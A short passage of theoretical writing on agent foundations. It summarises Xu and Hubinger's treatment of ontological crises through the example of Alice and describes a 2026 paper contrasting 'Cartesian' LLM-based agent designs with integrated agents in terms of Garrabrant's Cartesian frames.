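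Xu and Hubinger also consider ontological crises. Their example is Alice, who values certain states of a three-dimensional world and then learns that the world has four dimensions. They suggest that her utility function could be conditional on the world having three dimensions. When she learned otherwise, she would consider what to value next instead of extending the old function to cases it was not meant for. This gives her a reason to stop using the old goal, but no method for choosing a new one.

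*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "Cartesian" for the design of agents based on large language models, in which a symbolic interface connects a trained model at the core to a runtime, the software around the model. The paper argues that this separation makes agents easier to govern and to build from interchangeable parts, but can also make them oversensitive and create bottlenecks. Brains, by contrast, combine prediction with layers of feedback control. The paper treats "Cartesian agents" as one design among several and contrasts them with "integrated agents". Garrabrant's Cartesian frames do not require a physical division between a core and the parts around it, so we can write one for an integrated agent too.
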